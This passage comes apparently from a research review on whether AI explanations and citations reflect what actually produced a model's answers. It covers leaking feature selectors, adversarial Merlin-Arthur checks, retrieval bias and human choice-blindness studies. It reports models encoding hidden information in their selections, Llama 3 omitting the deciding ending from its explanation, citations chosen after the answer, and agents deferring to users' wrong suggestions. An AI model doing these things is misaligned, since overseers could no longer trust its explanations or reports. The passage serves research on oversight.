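Oosterhuis and colleagues found leakage in REAL-X without such a strict limit. They used ten random bits in five pairs, and set the label to the square of the number of pairs in which both bits were 1. Because they knew all 1,024 possible inputs, they could calculate the lowest error that any selector could achieve without leakage for a given average number of bits shown. REAL-X, L2X, INVASE and another method, TabNet, all had lower errors than this, so all must have leaked. TabNet predicted the label perfectly with two bits, although doing so without leakage would take at least one bit from each pair. The test is conclusive, but it works only on problems small enough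 to list every possible input.

REAL-X improved on its predecessors in some respects. On the benchmark where the sign of an eleventh feature determines which other features matter, Oosterhuis and colleagues found that REAL-X selected the eleventh feature almost every time, unlike L2X and INVASE. But it also selected many irrelevant features.

### Asking Llama 3 for every word it used

The selectors described so far were small networks trained to select evidence. Puli and colleagues also tested Llama 3, a general-purpose language model from Meta, by asking it to pick out the words it based its answers on.

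One experiment used 10,000 short film reviews generated from a template. Each review began "My day was … and the movie was …", with an adjective in each gap, and had one of two endings. One ending left the meaning unchanged ("that is it"), and the other reversed the adjectives ("oh wait, reverse the adjectives"). The ending is a control-flow feature because it determines which adjective describes the film.

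The prompt contained two worked examples that explained the role of the ending. It told the model to think step by step, decide whether the review was positive or negative, and justify the answer with words from the review. The model had to choose as few words as possible but include every word it had looked at.

In one review, the day was "resplendent", the film was "hollow" and the ending was "that is it". Llama 3 gave only "hollow" as its explanation. When the researchers changed the ending to the instruction to swap, the model gave only "resplendent". The ending affected which word the model chose but appeared in neither explanation. On more than 70% of the data, Llama 3 selected the adjective that described the film and left out the sentence that made that adjective relevant.

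To calculate a STRIPE-X score, Puli and colleagues kept only the 8,136 reviews whose selection was among the five most common. They fine-tuned versions of GPT-2, a much smaller language model, to estimate the probabilities, and used 1,017 of the reviews for the final test. The EVAL-X score was −0.497 and φ was 0.114, so the STRIPE-X score was −0.497 − 20 × 0.114 = −2.78, far below the threshold of −0.69.

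The omission rate is stronger evidence than the score because it doesn't depend on GPT-2's estimates. But the prompt set competing goals, and a model trying to use few words might drop the ending even if it could have named it when asked. Puli and colleagues suggest that finding a non-encoding explanation might require an extensive search over prompts, or fine-tuning guided by STRIPE-X. Their result comes from one model and one artificial template, and Llama 3 is now far behind the leading models. The result does show that encoding can arise without joint training, since nobody had trained Llama 3 together with a predictor that read its selections.

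### Revealing features one at a time

Oosterhuis and colleagues take a different approach with sequential unmasking without reversion, or SUWR. Instead of letting the selector read everything and then hide most of it, SUWR makes the selector work from the same evidence that it will eventually show:

1. Every feature starts out hidden.
2. From the values revealed so far, the selector calculates a probability of stopping, and a random draw decides whether it stops.
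3. If it continues, it uses the same values to choose one or more further features to reveal.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it stops or reaches a fixed number of rounds. It can never hide a feature again.
5. The predictor answers from the revealed features.

Each decision depends only on values that are already visible and stay visible. Changing a hidden value could not have changed any decision, so the probability of the final mask depends only on the values it shows, which is the condition for a selector without leakage.

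In the three-bit example, SUWR can reveal c first, then a if c is 1 or b if c is 0. An overseer sees two bits and can tell why the second one matters. The ban on reversion is essential because if the selector could hide c again after using it, the result would be the original encoding selector. For the patient with chest pain, SUWR would have to show the troponin result before using it to choose between a heart scan and an X-ray.

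The drawback is that the selector has seen nothing in the first round, so it must choose the first feature in the same way for every input. Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable if the selector must show exactly one feature and any combination of feature values can occur. In the four-patch images, a selector that shows only the photograph that counts must leak, because its choice depends on the hidden colour. An overseer who asks for the one word that best explains each answer may be asking for something that no selector can provide without leaking.

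SUWR came close to the calculated limit on the ten-bit problem without exceeding it. On the benchmark with eleven features, it always selected the control-flow feature and predicted the label better than the other selectors. Oosterhuis and colleagues suggest that leakage gives other methods more ways to overfit. On images of clothing, SUWR was more accurate with six small patches than a method that showed the same ten patches of every image. On handwritten digits, its advantage over that method almost disappeared once both methods showed more than about 30 pixels.

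Every round requires another run of the selector, which takes a lot of computation when there are many features. For the clothing images, Oosterhuis and colleagues reduced the number of rounds by revealing nine pixels at a time. They did not test SUWR on text. A language model that reads a whole review and then highlights some words does not meet SUWR's condition, regardless of its prompt, because the words it leaves out may have influenced its choice.

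### Adding a hostile selector

In *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2024) let the selector read the whole input but test its choices with an opponent. The names Merlin and Arthur come from complexity theory, where Arthur is a verifier who must decide whether to believe Merlin's proof. Here, Arthur is the predictor, and Merlin is a selector that shows it parts of the input to lead it to the correct label. A second selector, Morgana, shows parts of the same input to lead Arthur to the wrong label. Arthur receives the selected parts without being told which selector chose them, and it may answer "don't know".

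Like the attacker that taught a model to ignore full stops, Morgana makes a code costly to use. What the Merlin-Arthur design adds is a numerical guarantee based on two error rates, each measured in whichever class has the worse result:

- The completeness error, ε_c, is the share of cases in which the predictor fails to give the correct label from Merlin's selection.
- The soundness error, ε_s, is the share of cases in which Morgana gets it to give the wrong label. An answer of "don't know" does not count as an error here.

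The guarantee concerns the precision of Merlin's selections. To find the precision of a selected piece, take all the inputs that contain the same piece and calculate what share of them have the same label as the original. A full stop has a precision of 50% in the earlier set of reviews, since every positive and negative review contains one. It doesn't matter that the predictor can use it to answer correctly 90% of the time. Average precision is at least

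1 − ε_c − (κ/α)ε_s / [1 − ε_c + (κ/α)ε_s],

if the two classes are equally common. (This α has nothing to do with the weight in STRIPE-X.) If both errors are 10% and κ and α are both 1, precision is at least 80%. Each selection then carries an average of at least 0.28 bits of information about the label, out of a possible 1 bit.

The method can also detect a hidden control-flow feature. In the noise-free version of the three-bit example, Merlin shows whichever of a and b determines the label, and the predictor is always right. But when a and b differ, which is half the time, Morgana can show the irrelevant one and cause a wrong answer. With this soundness error of 50%, the method guarantees a precision of only 67% if κ and α are 1, while the true precision is 75%.

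### What the guarantee assumes

The number κ measures asymmetric feature correlation, a property of the data that can make the two error rates misleading. It is large when a set of features is spread across many inputs in one class but concentrated in a few inputs in the other. Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate it with two classes of seven pictures:

| | Six pictures | One picture |
|---|---|---|
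| Class A | A different fish in each | All six fruits |
| Class B | A different fruit in each | All six fish |

Merlin can show a fish for class A and a fruit for class B. This strategy fails for only one of the seven pictures in each class, and Morgana can fool the predictor only with those two pictures, so both errors are 1/7. But each fish appears once in class A and once in class B, so its precision is 50%, no better than a guess. Here κ is 6, and the formula guarantees a precision of only 36%. Someone who assumed κ was 1 would wrongly conclude that precision was at least 71%.

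Nobody currently has a practical way to check κ for a large dataset. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that κ cannot exceed the number of possible features in a single input. This limit is useful if each feature is a fixed-size rectangle in an image, but not if a feature can be any subset of the pixels. They conjecture that exploiting a large κ would be computationally hard for Merlin.

The other number, α, compares Morgana's success rate with Merlin's on inputs that contain the features Merlin relies on. Morgana may rarely fool the predictor only because it is too weak to find those features. Suppose the completeness error is 10% and the measured soundness error is 1%. Precision is then guaranteed to be at least 89% if α is 1, but only 80% if α is 0.1 and 37% if α is 0.01. An auditor would therefore need a hostile selector about as capable as the company's helpful one.

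An experiment on census data shows how such an audit could work. Wäldchen and colleagues trained a classifier to accept only men, let Merlin show it one of 12 features, and penalised Merlin for showing a person's sex. Without a soundness requirement, Merlin learned to show education for men and working hours for women, so the choice of feature signalled sex and the classifier could still discriminate. When they required a soundness of at least 90%, Merlin began to show sex again despite the penalty. A higher penalty made Merlin hide sex, but the classifier's accuracy then fell to 45%, so it could no longer discriminate.

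The experiment used data from which marital status and family relationship had been removed. When these features were available, Merlin could use them to communicate a person's sex, because they are correlated with it. The method exposes a code that the selector created, but not a proxy that already exists in the data.

The theory covers only two classes and assumes that the input fully determines the label. In tests on pairs of handwritten digits, the guaranteed precision was always below the measured precision, as it should be. The guarantee was close to the measured value when Merlin could show many pixels, but much lower when Merlin could show only a few.

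### Merlin-Arthur training for language models

In *Bounding Hallucinations*, Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues (2025) adapt this design to language models that answer questions from retrieved text. They hide each sentence or word in turn and measure how the model's answer probabilities change. Merlin then hides the 60% of the text whose removal least reduces the probability of the correct answer, while Morgana hides the 60% whose removal most increases the probability of a wrong one. The language model trains on both versions and the original text, and learns that it may decline to answer when the evidence is missing.

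They tested three models with one to four billion parameters. The table gives the soundness on questions that each model could answer correctly from the full text:

| Dataset and model | Before training | After standard training | After Merlin-Arthur training |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Llama 1B | 35% | 26% | 90% |
| HotpotQA, Llama 3B | 51% | 28% | 92% |
| HotpotQA, Qwen 4B | 39% | 24% | 92% |
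| TriviaQA, Llama 1B | 95% | 91% | 91% |
| TriviaQA, Llama 3B | 62% | 95% | 93% |
| TriviaQA, Qwen 4B | 91% | 92% | 85% |

The gains on HotpotQA were large, and accuracy on the full text was two or three percentage points higher than after standard training. On a third dataset, SQuAD2.0, soundness was at least 96%, compared with around 80% after standard training. There was no such gain on TriviaQA.

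Deiseroth and colleagues convert the errors into a lower bound on how much information the answer takes from the text. To fit the two-class theory, they treat the correct answer as one class and all other answers as the second. Their formula leaves out κ and α, which amounts to setting both to 1. Some published scores are hard to interpret. On TriviaQA, the smallest model had the same completeness (99%) and soundness (91%) under standard and Merlin-Arthur training, but its scores were 0.03 and 0.29 respectively, so something other than these two averages must affect the score.

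If Morgana misses evidence that would have fooled the model, the measured soundness is too high, and so is any bound that ignores α. *Bounding Hallucinations*, a company blog post by Parcalabescu about the same work, states that a weak Morgana can only make the bound too pessimistic, but the theorem by Wäldchen and colleagues implies the opposite.

The post also describes a test of newer models, run in August 2026 on the case file for a German hydrogen pipeline. The test had 100 questions, each about whether the project met a legal condition, and the file did not settle 22 of them. All the models had instructions to decline in such cases. A 30-billion-parameter model with Merlin-Arthur training declined 20 of the 22, while the same model without that training declined 11. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 each declined 16, and Claude Opus 5 declined six.

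This was a small test of the company's own method, and each model answered each question only once. The company's specially trained model gave five wrong verdicts and Opus 4.8 gave 15, but Opus 4.8 was more accurate overall. The company's model must therefore have lost accuracy through caution, by declining more than ten questions that the file did answer.

The test measures whether a model detects missing evidence, not whether it honestly reports the evidence it used. Merlin cannot supply that report either, because it needs the correct answer to select evidence and so works only in training and testing. The score measures a model's average behaviour on a test set, so it cannot certify an individual answer.

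None of these methods is yet an established test for reasons that a model writes in its own words. STRIPE-X and SUWR need a fixed set of inputs, each either shown or hidden, but a written reason can paraphrase several parts of the input at once or add facts that were never in it. Puli and colleagues name free-text explanations as an important direction for future work. Deiseroth and colleagues' definition of "context" covers reasoning traces, but they tested only retrieved passages.

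## Does retrieval give a model and its overseers a biased sample of documents?

Retrieval selects whole documents instead of words or pixels, often from a collection too large for any overseer to read. The usual arrangement, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), pairs a search system with a language model that answers from the results. The simplest version searches once, using the user's question as the query. A research agent writes its own queries, reads the results and searches again, so the answer it already favours can influence what it finds.

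### From query to citation

A typical agent narrows its evidence in five steps:

1. The model writes a query. If it already leans towards thinking a drug is safe, it may search for evidence of safety instead of evidence about side effects.
2. A retriever scores the documents against the query. Many systems use a dense retriever, a neural network that turns texts into lists of numbers and measures how closely two lists match. The retriever may favour an answer that it learned in its own training.
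3. The system keeps the few documents with the highest scores. This cut-off turns a small difference in score into a document's presence or absence.
4. The agent sees titles and short extracts, and chooses which documents to open. It may skip those that seem to disagree with it.
5. The model writes an answer and cites some of the documents. It may choose them because they agree with the answer, even if the answer came from somewhere else.

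### Ten documents on each side

Suppose that ten documents support a claim and ten oppose it, and that a leading query finds 80% of the supporting documents and 20% of the opposing ones. The model then sees eight supporting documents and two opposing ones. If it cites three of the eight, an overseer who checks the citations sees only support for the claim.

For a single question, this is ordinary one-sided search. The reader sees the wrong proportion of supporting and opposing documents, but the documents' stance can't correlate with the answer the model favours, because that answer doesn't vary.

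Across many questions, retrieval is a collider because whether a document is retrieved depends on both the answer the model favours and the document's stance. Suppose the model favours "yes" on half the questions and "no" on the rest, always searches for the answer it favours, and has a balanced collection of documents for each question. Half the documents in the full collections agree with the favoured answer, but 80% of the retrieved documents do. The odds ratio between favoured answer and stance therefore rises from 1 to (0.8 × 0.8)/(0.2 × 0.2) = 16. An overseer might take this agreement as a sign that the model's first guesses are good, but it would be just as high if every guess were wrong.

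### When a user suggests the wrong answer

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested for one-sided search using balanced collections of documents. They generated small fictional worlds so that models could not answer from memory. Each world had a question and at most a few dozen short documents. One question was who wrote an invented set of tables. In some trials, the user suggested a wrong author, said they were unsure and asked the agent to check. The agent could make up to eight calls to a keyword search tool and a tool for opening documents.

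The table shows how many percentage points each measure fell compared with trials in which the user made no suggestion. "Counter-evidence" means a document that supports the right answer.

| Model | Correct answers | Search returned counter-evidence | Agent opened counter-evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 |
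| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable loss on any measure. Xiao and Yu left out a tenth model, Fable 5, because too many of its responses were missing.

The agents went wrong at different steps. The two GPT models' searches stopped returning counter-evidence. Qwen3-Next's searches usually returned it, but the model often did not open it. The other three models in the table mostly failed after reading it. MiniMax still gave the suggested answer in about 45% of the trials in which it had opened a document supporting the right answer. A biased sample of documents therefore cannot explain all of the lost accuracy.

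The results for the GPT models show one-sided search within each question. They also have the collider structure across trials, because the user's suggestion was unrelated to the stance of the documents in the collection but related to the stance of those the agent retrieved. Xiao and Yu do not analyse the results this way, and they could not tell how much of the effect came from a preference for the suggested answer. A keyword search that includes a name returns documents containing it, even if the agent is trying to disprove the suggestion. Some models may also have deferred to the user.

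Xiao and Yu also tested whether the order of results affected answers. The first page always contained the same three documents, but they swapped the positions of the one supporting the right answer and the one supporting a wrong answer. Putting the latter first raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 to 66 percentage points in nine models. When the models received all the evidence in full without having to search, only Qwen3-Next showed a detectable order effect. The two conditions also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of choosing what to open. But the results for Opus 5 suggest that this choice matters. When the document supporting the wrong answer came first, Opus 5 never gave that answer in the 58 trials in which it opened the document supporting the right one, but gave it in 43% of the other 142.

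### Retrievers that favour familiar answers

A neutral query can still return a biased sample of documents. *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2026) tested eight dense retrievers on pairs of sentences that differed only in the answer they contained. For a question about George Washington's siblings, for example, the two sentences would name different people as his sibling. The study separately measured how much more probability each retriever's underlying language model assigned to one answer than to the other.

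The more strongly the model expected an answer, the more the retriever favoured the sentence containing it, with correlations from 0.21 to 0.52 depending on the retriever. In a harder test, one sentence stated the relationship in the query but gave an unexpected answer, while the other contained the expected answer but stated a different relationship. The correlations were weaker, at 0.13 to 0.30, but still positive for all eight retrievers. All the sentences came from templates, and the sample included only cases in which the model favoured the standard answer, so the results do not show how often this preference changes what a real search returns.

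This bias comes from the retriever's training, not from the model that writes the answer. But if both were trained on similar text, they may be biased toward the same answer. The retrieved documents would then look like independent support for the answer the model would have given without them.

### Relevance against polish

Ranking can also create a collider effect, like the earlier one between relevance and confident tone, even when it favours neither side of a debate. Suppose 100 documents each have a relevance score and a polish score from 1 to 10, and every combination of scores occurs exactly once, so the two traits are independent. A retriever ranks the documents by the sum of the two scores and keeps the top ten, which are those with a total of at least 17.

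| Relevance | Number retrieved | Average polish |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 8.5 |
| 9 | 3 | 9.0 |
| 8 | 2 | 9.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 10.0 |

Among the ten retrieved documents, relevance and polish have a correlation of −0.5, because a document with a relevance of 7 needs perfect polish to be retrieved, while one with a relevance of 10 needs a polish of only 7. An overseer who reads only these ten could conclude that well-written documents tend to be less useful. Retrieving more documents does not help much, since the correlation is also −0.5 among the top 55.

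Retrievers rank documents partly on traits other than relevance. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) compared pairs of documents over 250 queries and found that retrievers favoured documents that were short, matched the query near the beginning, repeated names or used the query's exact words. When a document without the answer had several of these traits, even the best retrievers ranked it below the document with the answer less than 10% of the time.

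These preferences make a collider effect likely, but the experiments compared scores for pairs of documents and did not measure whether relevance and the other traits became correlated among the documents that a search returned. Measuring this would require rating the relevance of both the returned documents and a random sample of the rejected ones. No published study appears to have done so for a working RAG system.

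*From Association to Causation* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) explicitly describes a retrieved document as a collider. It divides a document's keywords into those shared with the query and the rest, and argues that retrieval makes the query and the remaining keywords dependent. It uses this to re-rank results by how closely the remaining keywords match the query. The method moved a relevant guideline from sixth place into the top three in a company's collection of 471 documents, but did worse than ordinary similarity ranking on three public benchmarks. The paper calls the causal argument a heuristic and does not measure a collider effect. Its causal graph also cannot show whether the dependence is positive or negative, and the re-ranking method requires it to be positive.

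### How one-sided documents affect answers

In other studies, researchers supply the skewed documents, so the results show how a biased sample affects an answer but not how often search produces one. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) added source-based documents arguing for one side of each of 210 controversial questions. When these made up an average of 19% of the debate documents on a topic, the answers of all four models tested shifted towards that side. Smaller shares produced smaller shifts. Checking each claim for accuracy would not have revealed this bias.

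Even a few false documents can have a large effect. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) added one misleading document to the material available to research agents, including Gemini Deep Research. The share of reports endorsing the document's false conclusion rose from 0% to an average of 54.7%.

One-sided answers are also common in commercial products. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked research agents leading questions on debated topics and counted an answer as one-sided unless it included points both for and against. The rate was 54.7% for GPT-5's research mode, 63.1% for YouChat's and 94.8% for Copilot's. They did not compare the answers with everything the agents could have found, so the cause could be the agents' search queries, the ranking of results, the way the answers were written or a real imbalance in the available sources.

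### Confidence in wrong answers

A skewed sample is more dangerous if it also makes a model surer of itself. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, compared three versions of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B. One answered from memory, one had instructions to use web search, and one had also received training in using search. On questions that all three got wrong, average confidence rose at each stage:

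| Question set | Memory only | Search by instruction | Search after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |

Using the same questions for all three versions rules out the possibility that search merely changed which questions the model got wrong. But much of the increase came with the extra training, which may have affected confidence in other ways. On mathematics problems, confidence in wrong answers fell when the model could run code. Xuan and colleagues attribute the contrast to search results being noisy and code giving definite feedback. They did not test whether one-sided selection contributed.

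In *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, Yigit-Sert (2026) gave GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 three false passages for questions they could answer from memory. Both models no longer gave the right answer in about 56% of cases. The same happened in about 40% of cases even when they were given Wikipedia passages that should have supported it.

Yigit-Sert also rated how assertive the wrong answers sounded, on a scale from 0 to 2. Answers based on false passages scored about 1.6 points higher than those based on the Wikipedia passages, so the Wikipedia-based answers averaged at most about 0.4. This suggests that many of them were hedged or were admissions of uncertainty. Some of the measured rise in confidence may therefore come from the model repeating a clear but false statement instead of declining to answer.

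Retrieval does not always cause overconfidence. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025), one useful passage among nine irrelevant ones made a model's confidence closely match its accuracy, and models with a useful passage tended to be slightly underconfident. For web agents, *BrowseConf* (2025) reports that answers with a stated confidence of 90–94% were right at most 53% of the time. Without a comparison to answers given without search, this result cannot show that retrieval caused the overconfidence.

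None of these confidence studies isolated the effect of selection. That would require giving a model equal numbers of true documents on the same question, chosen at random in one condition and by the model's own leading query in the other.

### Citations added after the answer

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also helped to produce the statement. A model that knows from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany may state this and then cite whichever document agrees. The citation is then correct but unfaithful, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization.

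Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model designed for RAG, by copying a few words from one of its answers into another document and asking the question again. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when it was a random document. The rate was 57% for documents that the model had considered relevant but not cited, and 55% for documents it had cited for something else. The test assumes that the added words do not change how the model arrives at its answer, but the researchers did not verify this.

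Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B with a control. In one example, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about Ledger. When they added four words from that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead. The model switched its citation in this way for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on other web pages.

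The researchers' control also revealed a selection effect in their test. They had chosen only passages that the model already cited for another sentence, so without any added words, the model cited 100% of them somewhere in its answer. With the added words, it cited 79–90% of them, so that high rate alone is not evidence of post-rationalization. When the researchers counted only citations for the copied claim, the added words raised the rate by 11 to 20 points.

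*Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tests more directly whether models use the passages they are given. The researchers changed a fact, usually a date, wherever it appeared in the retrieved passages. If the model still gave the original, it must have relied on memory. Depending on the model, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims they could classify came from memory. The rate also depended on the size of the change. For one model, it was 4.6% when they moved dates by two to five years and 16.3% when they moved them by more than a century. In the four larger models, 89–100% of the claims from memory carried a citation, about the same as for claims from the passages.

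Abbas and colleagues then tried to identify the claims that came from memory with an entailment model, a classifier that judges whether one text supports another. It did no better than chance. They explain that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. This is a good reason to expect such checks to fail on ordinary documents, but it does not fully explain this result. They had removed the original date from every passage, so the cited passage contradicted the claim, and a careful checker should have noticed the contradiction. The experiment therefore also shows that entailment models can miss a changed date.

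These studies show that models choose some citations because the cited passages agree with the answer. An overseer who finds that every cited passage supports the answer therefore learns little about whether the model got the answer from those passages. A similar question is whether the reasons a model writes in its own words led to its answer.

### Searching for the other side

One remedy is to tell the agent to look for counter-evidence. Xiao and Yu tried this in the trials with a wrong suggestion, and the results varied widely by model. Qwen3-Next opened counter-evidence 22.5 points more often, and its accuracy rose by 23.0 points. GLM-5's accuracy rose by 30.1 points, though it opened counter-evidence hardly any more often. MiniMax opened counter-evidence 7.0 points more often, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points. Telling Qwen3-Next instead to read at least one source for each candidate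 answer barely changed its accuracy.

A query that contains the favoured answer can also help, if the system uses it to test that answer. In *CounterRefine*, Huang and Deng (2026) had a model draft an answer, search again with the draft in the query, and then keep or revise it. In one case the draft named the wrong winner of an oceanography award, and searching for that name brought up a list that included the right winner. On 4,326 factual questions, the share of correct answers rose from 63.7% to 67.7% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 67.3% to 73.1% with GPT-5. In the Claude run, the revisions improved 180 results and harmed eight. On a smaller set of 300 questions, variants of the method, including one that searched again with the original question, performed about equally well. The gain may therefore come mainly from looking at the evidence a second time.

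Experiments with people suggest that changing the search system works better than warning its users. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports that prompting people to correct for their own narrow searches had limited effect. Search engines and chatbots that returned broader results led people to update their beliefs more. According to Scientific American, participants rated the broader results just as useful and relevant as the narrower ones.

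Yang and colleagues built a similar correction into a RAG system. A classifier labels each retrieved document's stance, and the system gives the model two supporting documents, two opposing ones and one neutral one, with an instruction to avoid bias. This moved the average stance of the answers closer to zero by 0.106 to 0.350, on a scale from −1 (every answer opposes) to +1 (every answer supports). The reduction was statistically significant in six of the eight settings they tested.

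A quota can balance only the documents that the search has found. In the example with ten documents on each side, suppose the leading query has an independent 20% chance of finding each opposing document. About 38% of searches will then find fewer than two of them, which is too few to fill the quota. A fixed quota can also create an imbalance. If 19 of 20 sound studies support a claim, showing equal numbers from each side makes a near-consensus look like an even split.

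## Do written reasoning steps gather support for an answer already chosen?

A language model often writes out reasoning before it answers. This chain of thought may produce the answer. It may instead be post-hoc rationalization, which gives reasons that did not produce the choice, much as a model can add a citation to a claim it would have made anyway. It may also be motivated reasoning, which stresses support for a preferred conclusion and plays down objections. Psychologists looked for these faults in people long before language models existed.

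### The reasons people give for their choices

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson argued that people are poor at reporting what influenced their judgments. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers looked at four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

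In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words before a word-association task. The pair "ocean–moon", for example, was meant to make students more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Eight such pairs doubled the average frequency of the target answers, from 10% to 20%. The students almost never mentioned the pairs when explaining their answers. They said instead that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. Those statements may well have been true, but they left out the influence of the word pairs.

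Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their results cannot show how often people are wrong in daily life. They added that this attempt to select for errors had largely failed, because they predicted the real influences no better than the participants reported them. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, objected that Nisbett and Wilson had reviewed earlier research selectively, and that their data did not hold up after accounting for participants' responses to what an experiment seems to demand. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects on philosophical grounds that the stockings study tests knowledge of what caused a decision process, not knowledge of the process itself. A shopper might correctly report having compared the stockings for softness without knowing that their order had affected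 the comparison.

People do much better when they report on factors that they deliberately weighed. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had participants make 100 choices between pairs of homes or films. Each option had nine attributes, such as a home's size or the quality of a film's plot. Participants then rated how much weight they had given each attribute. The average correlation between these ratings and the weights estimated from their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. Participants were also more accurate than observers who had seen all their choices, which suggests that they were not simply inferring their reasons from their own behaviour.

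About half the participants in the studies of homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report. When those participants were excluded, the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82. These results are compatible with the stockings study because Morris and colleagues showed participants every attribute that could matter, whereas the shoppers had no reason to think position was relevant.

### Reasons for a choice nobody made

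Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the participant had rejected, then asked the participant to explain the choice. Participants immediately noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%). Including later reports, they noticed no more than 26%. They did no better when the two faces looked less alike.

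Most participants explained a choice they had not made. Independent raters, who did not know which explanations followed a swap, found those explanations just as confident, detailed and emotional as the others. Some participants cited a feature that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair after choosing a blonde woman. Others described the face they had originally chosen, for example praising a woman's smile when the woman in the photograph they now held looked solemn.

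Johansson and colleagues called the effect choice blindness. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010) found it in shoppers choosing jam and tea. They noticed no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

Other researchers have also found that few people report swaps immediately, but many more report them afterwards. In a Singaporean experiment with 32 people, described in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014), participants immediately reported 16.9% of swaps. By the time they had been asked a general question about problems with the task, 75% of participants had reported a swap, though Taya and colleagues caution that some of the later reports may be guesses. Adolescents in *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice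 Blindness in Adolescents and Children* (2014) noticed about 10% of swaps immediately and 55–58% in retrospect. The figures in *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* (2018) were 18.9% immediately and 60.9% at any point. Detection also depends on the material. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* (2018), participants detected 34% of swaps between neutral faces but only 18% between sad ones.

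Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* that people often notice a swap but hesitate to mention it. Participants' pupils, which tend to widen with surprise, widened after swaps whether or not the participants reported them. Pupil size alone cannot establish that people noticed, since pupils might respond to something a person has not consciously noticed, but many participants also said afterwards that they had noticed more than they reported. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025), in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, similarly found that people report more swaps when the experimenter seems unreliable.

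These findings weaken the claim that people are blind to their own choices. They are weaker evidence against the claim that people can readily justify a choice they did not make, because participants who noticed the swap and said nothing often justified the choice anyway.

### Four ways to connect question, reasoning and answer

With a language model, researchers can rewrite the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, used this to distinguish four causal structures:

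- In a causal chain, instruction → reasoning → answer, the instruction affects the answer only through the written steps.
- With a common cause, reasoning ← instruction → answer, the model produces the steps and the answer separately. The steps explain an answer that did not come from them.
- In a full connection, the answer depends on both the instruction and the steps, so the model's behaviour is a mixture of reasoning and explaining.
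- In isolation, neither has a detectable effect. The answer comes directly from the question, perhaps from memory, or from chance.

Bao and colleagues tested whether a model's reasoning steps affect its answer by replacing the numbers in the steps with random digits or, in logic problems, negating the last third of the statements. They also supplied correct steps. To test whether the instruction directly affects the answer, they kept the question and steps fixed and either reworded the instruction or added a sentence suggesting a wrong answer.

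The accuracy of GPT-3.5 Turbo on two tasks illustrates the difference:

| What the model received | School word problems | Addition |
|---|---|---|
| Its own steps | 74.2% | 78.2% |
| Its own steps with random digits | 1.8% | 76.4% |
| Correct steps | 100% | 76.8% |
| Its own steps and a wrong suggestion | 74.6% | 22.8% |

The word problems fit a causal chain, because the answer followed the steps and a suggestion in the prompt had almost no effect. Addition fits a common cause, because ruining the model's digit-by-digit calculation barely affected the sum, while a suggestion often changed it. More than 60% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's incorrect calculations also ended in a correct sum, as did 74% of GPT-4's.

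Bao and colleagues tested four models on six tasks. Of the 24 model-task combinations, four were causal chains, five had a common cause, ten were mixtures of the two and five showed neither link. The reasoning had a clear effect on the answer in the 14 chains and mixtures, and no clear effect in the other ten combinations.

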